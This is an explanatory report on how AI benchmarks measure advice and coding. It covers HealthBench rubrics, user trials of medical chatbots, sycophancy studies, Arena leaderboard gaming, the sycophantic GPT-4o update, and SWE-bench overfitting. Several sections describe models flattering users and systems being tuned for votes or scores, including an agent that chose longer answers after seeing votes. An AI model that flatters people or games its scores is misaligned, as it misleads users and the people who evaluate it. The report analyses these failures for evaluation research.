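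Every conversation has its own rubric. A criterion carries positive points if it describes something the reply should contain, and negative points if it describes an error or a danger. An AI judge, originally GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, set out the calculation:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met}}{\text{total of the positive points}}$$

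A model's overall score is the average across conversations, with anything below zero counted as zero. Here is an invented rubric for a user with sudden chest pain, applied to one reply:

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | 9 | yes | 9 |
| Tells the user not to drive | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Asks about other symptoms, such as breathlessness | 6 | no | 0 |
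| Explains why the pain may be urgent | 4 | yes | 4 |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes | −10 | no | 0 |

The positive points add up to 24, so the reply scores 18/24, or 0.75. If it also suggested waiting, it would score 8/24, or 0.33. A reply that said only "call an ambulance and don't drive" would score 0.58, although it might be just as likely to save the user's life as the first reply. The points reflect how much physicians think each item matters, not its measured effect on patients.

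Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. In one, about chest pain and graded on 25 criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. This reply scored 0.51 under a literal translation of the original rubric, which assumed a user in Brazil. That rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers and deducted points for not suggesting aspirin. The same reply scored 0.84 under the version that Japanese physicians had adapted.

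The adaptation barely changed the ranking of the 18 models tested. The two versions had a Kendall correlation of 0.82, so they ranked about 91% of model pairs in the same order. A benchmark can therefore rank models sensibly while scoring particular pieces of advice wrongly, and those particular pieces are what patients receive. More than a third of the problems that the reviewers corrected came from the original HealthBench, including a criterion that took off eight points for sound first-aid instructions.

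### Agreement with physicians, and current scores

GPT-4.1's verdicts matched those of physicians about as well as physicians matched one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report a macro F1 score of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. This score accounts for both missed and mistaken verdicts and weights "met" and "not met" equally. A perfect grader would score 1.

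They also analysed 60,896 verdicts by physicians, who disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Hardly any of the disagreement arose because some physicians were stricter than others. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked important context, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest was specific to the case.

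HealthBench scores rose quickly. OpenAI reports 32.0% for GPT-4o, 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. On a harder subset, the same models scored 0.0%, 31.6% and 46.2%. But a good average can still include dangerous replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that worst-case performance on HealthBench is about a third lower.

Among newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 62.7% on the Japanese version, Claude Opus 5.5 61.3% and GPT-6.1-Sol 57.4%. These scores cannot be compared with the English ones. The 18 models scored lowest, 38% on average, on context awareness, which includes finding out what the user has left out.

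In April 2026 OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, which covers conversations with clinicians. About a third of its examples come from physicians who were looking for weaknesses in the models. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, published by Becker's Physician Leadership, reports scores of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 alone and 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. The comparison covers written replies, but physicians also examine and question patients.

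### When people ask the questions

The most direct comparison between a model's answers and people's decisions is a randomised trial at the University of Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Andrew Bean led the trial, as well as the review of 445 benchmark articles. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, including one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it.

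The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* gives the results:

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure, and they may have done worse at identifying conditions. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that participants who used search engines identified the condition more than 40% of the time, a statistically significant difference from those who used chatbots.

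The models could name the condition, but the participants mostly failed to benefit from this. The choice of action matters more to a patient, and the models got it wrong 44% of the time even with all the facts, so better communication would not have fixed those errors.

University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes three causes of the gap. Participants often did not know which facts to give the model, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and the answers mixed good and bad suggestions that participants struggled to tell apart. Two participants described symptoms of the same condition, bleeding around the brain, to GPT-4o. One wrote of suddenly developing "the worst headache ever" and got advice to seek medical help immediately. The other wrote of a "terrible headache" and got advice to rest in a dark room for a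 possible migraine. Some participants also ignored a correct diagnosis.

A rough calculation shows why a better model may help so little. Suppose that users mention the decisive symptom 60% of the time, that the model then gives the right advice 95% of the time, and that users recognise and follow it 65% of the time. A test that supplies all the facts measures only the second of these rates. If the advice is useless when users don't mention the symptom, the whole process succeeds in 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.65, or 37%, of cases. A perfect model would raise this only to 39%, while getting users to mention the symptom 90% of the time would raise it to 56%.

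The participants were acting, however. Someone with a real headache can notice a stiff neck when the chatbot asks about it and has more reason to read the answer carefully, but may be too frightened or ill to do so. The trial can't show whether real patients would do better or worse than the participants did.

The models also date from 2024, and according to Crooks and Liars (2026), OpenAI replied that current versions of ChatGPT answer health questions much better. HealthBench results support that, since GPT-4o scored less than half as much as GPT-5. But the models in the trial could already name the condition 95% of the time, so lack of knowledge was hardly the problem. A newer model would help users identify conditions mainly if it asked better questions or gave clearer answers, and testing this would require repeating the trial with current models.

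### The missing follow-up question

A doctor who hears "terrible headache" will ask how suddenly it began. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that models had enough knowledge to ask such questions, but that their training did not make asking a goal. Models first learn to continue text, which does not teach them to notice what is missing from it, and then learn to produce replies that people like. This explanation of the trial's results is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

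*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models that had to request clinical information one item at a time. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 68.1%. Models that obtained more of the available information tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69. Some models may be better at both asking and diagnosing, so the correlation doesn't prove that extra questions would help a given model.

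Physicians seem to ask questions more efficiently than language models do. On *MedRoundsQA* (2026), which tests consultations over several turns, physicians diagnosed 29 of 60 cases on average, compared with 19 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17 for GPT-4o, and used about 40% fewer turns.

A model can earn points on HealthBench for asking about missing facts, but the test ends with that reply. The user never answers, so the score cannot reflect whether the model asked the right question or made good use of the answer. Simulated users could continue the conversation more cheaply than real ones, but the Oxford researchers concluded that simulated conversations, like existing benchmarks, failed to predict the difficulties people had.

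### Advice that people follow

The nurse's question about her job has no right answer, unlike the diagnosis in a medical scenario, so researchers have to ask people later how they are doing. The UK AI Security Institute did this in July 2025. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,302 UK residents who each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to the same model about hobbies.

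Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. More than 60% did so even when an AI judge had classed the advice as high-stakes.

The advice did well on the kind of check a benchmark might apply. Only 0.09% of the model's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and the researchers blocked those. But people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse right afterwards than the hobby group, and by the follow-up there was no clear difference. People who had followed the advice reported better well-being than those who had not, but so did people who had followed suggestions about their hobbies. Those who followed suggestions in either group may have been more motivated to begin with.

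The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it shows only that advice helped people no more than a chat about hobbies did. Both might have been better or worse than no chat at all. General well-being after three weeks is also an imprecise measure of career advice. The nurse could make an excellent decision and still feel anxious for those weeks because she hadn't yet told her manager.

The trial also showed how hard it is to grade personal advice. To train the program that screened the messages, the researchers had clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors grade sample replies for harm. The experts' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.11 to 0.35, depending on the field. The researchers dropped the least consistent graders, but an advice benchmark built on such grades would still depend heavily on which experts its makers hired.

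### Advice that people like

Flattery can make people rate advice more highly while worsening their judgment. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common flattery is, using 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The 11 models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

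They then ran two experiments on what flattery does to people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves as the writer of such a post and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The differences below, all on seven-point scales, are between the flattering and the critical version:

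| | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the flattering version more and were more willing to use it again. If the nurse had asked about a quarrel with a colleague, the reply she rated higher might have made her less likely to apologise.

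It is unclear how much of this effect comes from flattery, because the researchers instructed the critical version in the live experiment to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", rather than to give balanced advice. Some of the difference may therefore come from people becoming defensive or more willing to apologise because they were attacked, and some of the lower ratings may come from dislike of being scolded. It is also hard to say that people in real conflicts should have been more willing to apologise, since nobody had heard the other side. The experiment with imagined conflicts is stronger on this point, because readers had already judged the writers to be in the wrong. Both experiments measured intentions, and nobody checked who actually apologised.

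Still, the results seriously weaken the case for treating votes as evidence of good advice. A rubric written by experts should be less vulnerable, as long as it penalises unwarranted agreement.

Ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to the advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How competent and useful they thought it was depended more on repeated use than on whether it adapted to them. People may also see little difference between models. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople gave every model's medical answers similarly favourable ratings, though such a small group could easily miss a difference.

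### Effects on real care

Trials with real patients show that a good outcome can be hard to define. For *Directional AI Advice* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues randomly offered patients at a large Chinese hospital a chatbot to consult before their appointments. The experiment covered more than 10,000 visits. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, but the offer lowered the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%.

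These changes match the advice. The chatbot nearly always attached warnings when it mentioned antibiotics or traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. A grader could reasonably give each of those warnings full marks. The researchers could not determine how many of the missing prescriptions patients needed, so it is unclear whether patients benefited. They saw no sign of worse health in the short term. Patients with access to the chatbot reported lower satisfaction and less intention to follow their doctor's advice, although some of these survey estimates were imprecise.

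*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 US adults, through Google's health app, either a basic chatbot or one of two versions designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated conversations with the specialised versions as more comprehensive, and people who used them also felt prepared more often. But every group used a chatbot, and users answered the survey right after the conversation, so the results do not show whether the appointments went better.

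### "The benchmark measures the model"

Benchmark makers can reply that HealthBench was not meant to measure what users do with a model's answers. A correct answer is still correct if someone ignores it, just as a medical textbook is still correct if a student misreads it.

That reply is enough when the claim is only about the model. A benchmark can show a developer whether a new version still tells people with chest pain to call an ambulance, while a trial with thousands of people would be slow and expensive. A bad result is also informative by itself. If a model recommends the wrong action when it has all the facts, as those in the Oxford trial did 44% of the time, users who supply fewer facts are unlikely to get better recommendations. The reply is also stronger when the user is a clinician, who knows which facts matter and can recognise a bad answer, although clinicians make mistakes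 too.

A high score on advice is not enough to support a company's or health service's claim that the public will make better decisions with a chatbot. The textbook comparison fails here because a chatbot takes part in the conversation and can ask for a missing fact or put the urgent instruction first. If one model does this better than another, that is a difference between the models, even though it shows up only in use. In the earlier calculation, a model that gave the right advice only 85% of the time but drew out the decisive symptom from 90% of users would succeed in 50% of cases, compared with 37% for the model that was right 95% of the time.

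Adam Mahdi, the senior author of the Oxford trial, compares the testing chatbots need with clinical trials of drugs. Drug researchers can judge a drug partly by its effect on blood pressure because earlier trials showed that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes. For HealthBench scores to stand in for outcomes in the same way, trials would have to show that people do better with higher-scoring models. The Oxford trial compared only three models, and the experiments on well-being and flattery each gave participants advice from GPT-4o alone, so none of these studies could establish that link.

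## Do the scores still mean the same when models are trained for them?

If trials showed that people make better decisions with models that score higher on HealthBench, developers would have a strong reason to train for HealthBench. After that training, higher scores might no longer predict better decisions. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

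### How a correlation breaks

Here are four invented models on an advice benchmark whose grader gives higher scores to both sound advice and long answers. Each score is five times the mark out of ten that an expert would give the advice, plus one point for every 20 tokens in the answer.

| Model | Expert's mark | Length | Score | New length | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 7 | 500 | 60 | 500 | 60 |
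| F | 6 | 400 | 50 | 400 | 50 |
| G | 5 | 300 | 40 | 300 | 40 |
| H | 4 | 200 | 30 | 900 | 65 |

At first, the models that give better advice also write longer answers, perhaps because they cover more of what matters. The scores rank the models in the same order as the expert does, so the rank correlation is 1. Then H's developer trains the model to write 900-token answers without improving its advice. H moves from last place to first in the scores, and the correlation falls to −0.2.

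To gain those 35 points through better advice alone, H would have to raise its mark from 4 to 11, but the scale stops at 10. Training that rewards only the score will therefore mostly produce longer answers, whether or not the developer wants them. At least one of the agents in RSI Arena's second stage deliberately chose longer answers after seeing the votes.

If all four developers trained their models to write 900 tokens, the scores would be 80, 75, 70 and 65, and the ranking would be right again. But every score would have risen by at least 20 points with no improvement in the advice. The ranking goes wrong when some developers try harder than others to raise their scores, or have better means of doing so.

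### Private testing on Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena gave a few companies better means of training their models to score well on it. The study combined data on two million contests and 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

Arena lets companies test unreleased models under anonymous labels, and it publishes scores only for models that become public. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025, and none from academic labs. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several variants. Cohere itself had tested nine models before release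 in 2025.

A company that tests many variants and releases the one with the highest rating benefits partly from luck. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different labels, and it received ratings of 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If a company tested 27 identical variants with the same margin of error, the highest rating would be, on average, about 20 points above their true rating.

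The researchers' simulation produced bigger gains, but they describe it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena has the better argument about luck. It objected that the result depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. Its own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and this advantage shrinks as new votes come in after release.

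But variants also differ in how much voters like them. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, each slightly better on different benchmarks. The versions were rated 1097 and 1059, a gap that chance would not easily explain. *Feedback on Figure 7*, which presents Arena's side, argues that such differences are no problem because helping developers select the best model is part of what a benchmark is for.

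That is a good answer only if the variant people like most is also the best one. With accurate ratings, the top variant out of 27 will be about two standard deviations above the average variant in rating. If ratings and the quality of advice correlate at 0.3 among the variants, the top variant will be only about 0.6 standard deviations above average in the quality of its advice. The rest of its lead will come from other things that voters like. Fresh votes can't correct this, because the new voters probably like the same things. Choosing among variants by their ratings can therefore have the same effect as training for the ratings.

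### Training on Arena's data

Companies also learn from Arena what its visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%. They estimate that 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. LMArena countered that open models made up 40.9%, which is close to the sum of the estimates for the two open groups. It said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

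Past Arena prompts help a developer prepare for future ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. To estimate how much this data helps, the researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They had GPT-4o compare each version's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects and the predecessor of MMLU-Pro.

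| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, a rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% equals a gain of about 200 rating points. Models trained in the ordinary way that were this far apart would usually also differ clearly in exam scores, but here the exam scores did not rise.

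Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to Arena and may be overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of a test. The scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, are weak evidence for that. This kind of training mainly teaches a model how to respond to requests, so MMLU scores might have stayed flat even if the answers had become much more helpful. Experts would have to grade the answers to settle the matter. LMArena also objects, fairly, that Arena-Hard uses fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment did not measure the effect on votes. It does show that a developer can more than double a model's Arena-Hard score without any gain on MMLU.

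### What Arena changed

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, from mid-2025, promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the leaderboard. In July 2025 Arena improved the weighting that offsets unequal numbers of contests and strengthened its limits on repeated prompts. Since September 2025, if a model was tested anonymously before its release, Arena has marked its score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

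Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants and see the results privately. Arena still gives them conversations from those tests to improve their models, and it now promises to release only portions of its data to the public. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a company can test at a time, for example to three.

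Willison criticised Arena's first reply for not addressing the practice of testing dozens of models and publishing only the best score. The later changes reduce the effect of luck, but a company can still pick the variant that best suits voters' tastes.

### Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o

Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 showed what can happen when developers aim for approval. The announcement, reproduced by Willison, gave an Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download. Arena's staff responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted in Willison's *12 posts tagged “lm-arena”*. They published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests and added the downloadable version to the site.

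Several testers reported that Maverick performed very differently on Arena than on other platforms, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the downloadable version 15th of the 101 models on its capability index at the time, so that version was not weak, but the advertised rating belonged to a different model. Arena now requires a company that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and removes the model from the leaderboard if it does not.

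OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter people, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling it out to ordinary users on 25 April. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. This early assessment doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

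Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

The trial with users was badly suited to finding this fault because it measured approval, which the training had rewarded. Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to rate flattering advice more highly. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, and a model can become more flattering without getting worse at maths or code.

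### Training for SWE-bench Verified

Flattery and long answers don't raise a score that comes from running tests, but training for a coding benchmark can still change what the score means. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) examines seven models that other teams had trained to do well on SWE-bench Verified. The teams trained existing models on step-by-step records of agents fixing bugs. If this improved general coding ability, the trained models should also beat the models they started from on other coding tasks.

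The researchers chose tasks that should have favoured the seven, all from Django, a tool for building websites that supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. For each of 359 methods (small units of a program), a model had to write the method from a description, complete a half-written version, and repair a broken one using an error report. The researchers checked the code with Django's own tests. They also used 341 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, which are self-contained programming puzzles.

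The table gives the change from the original model, in percentage points:

| Trained model | SWE-bench Verified | Write | Complete | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
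| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model gained at least 13 points on SWE-bench Verified, but 18 of the 28 other results got worse. Six of the seven models became worse at repair, which looks like the task closest to fixing bugs. Six became slightly better at writing methods, so the training may have had a small benefit beyond SWE-bench. Each model attempted each task only once, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

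The training also made SWE-bench Verified scores a misleading guide to other coding ability. Skywork-SWE scores 38.0% on it, while Qwen3-32B, a general model without this extra training, scores 23.0%. But on LiveCodeBench, Skywork-SWE scores 27.3% and Qwen3-32B scores 61.0%.

Some of the losses on the Django tasks came from formatting. The models had been trained inside agent software, which lets them open files and run commands over many steps, whereas the Django tasks required a single reply. In 47% of the cases where the original model succeeded and a trained model failed, the trained model produced badly indented code or output that the testing program could not read. The other 53% were more substantial errors, such as code that ran but gave the wrong result.

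When the method-writing task was run inside agent software with a limit of ten steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B got 39.6% of the methods right, compared with 8.6% for the model it started from. So the training carried over to a new task in a familiar setting. But the original model got 64.1% right with a single reply and no agent software, and the trained one needed a limit of 75 steps to reach 63.5%. The trained model seems to have learned more about working as an agent than about writing code. That is useful to someone who wants an agent, but it is a narrower skill than "coding ability" suggests.

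Training on other tasks had similarly narrow effects. Shibaev and colleagues trained separate versions of two models to write, complete or repair Django methods. All six versions improved at the task they were trained on, by 5 to 23 points, but they got worse in 13 of 18 comparisons on other tasks.

These were openly available models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and most of the training aimed at one kind of task. Leading developers train for many tasks at once, and Shibaev and colleagues accept that recent general models have improved across a broad range of benchmarks. Their results are a reason to be cautious about claims based on one or two coding scores, but they don't show that leading models' progress is an illusion.

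### The two failures compared

Skywork-SWE probably is better at fixing the kind of bug in SWE-bench Verified, but the claim that it is better at coding in general does not hold. Training for an open-ended benchmark can undermine even the claim that a model answers the benchmark's prompts well. In the invented example, H's advice was no better on the prompts that took it to first place. The claim that users prefer the model can still be true, since the users who tried the new GPT-4o did like it.

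A coding score that has become misleading is also easier to detect. Shibaev and colleagues could run different tests and count the failures, whereas checking advice takes experts or a long follow-up. A developer could therefore train for votes for a long time before anyone noticed that the scores had become misleading.

### Defences

Fresh prompts stop developers from training on a benchmark's exact questions, but a long or flattering answer can win over a grader as easily on a new prompt as on an old one. Similarly, hidden tests would expose a model that had memorised the answers to SWE-bench Verified, but a model that had practised on similar bugs would probably do well on those tests too.

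Style control adjusts scores directly for a grader's tastes. In the invented example, subtracting the points for length would put H back in last place. When Li and colleagues first applied the adjustment to Arena, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models. But it corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added adjustments for emojis and emotional tone after newer models began to seem more expressive.

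Using several different kinds of benchmark is the best of these defences, because a trick that raises one score seldom raises them all. Longer answers don't help on a multiple-choice exam, and practice at fixing bugs raised LiveCodeBench scores only a little. The benchmarks have to differ in their graders as well as their subjects. Developers can also train for each well-known benchmark in turn, so at least one test should be one they have not used to train the model or to choose between versions.

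Shibaev and colleagues recommend that a team choosing a model for its own project have people try the candidates on the team's real tasks. OpenAI had an independent check of this kind from its expert testers, but it overruled their doubts about GPT-4o. It has since committed to blocking a release over such doubts, even when trials with users look good.
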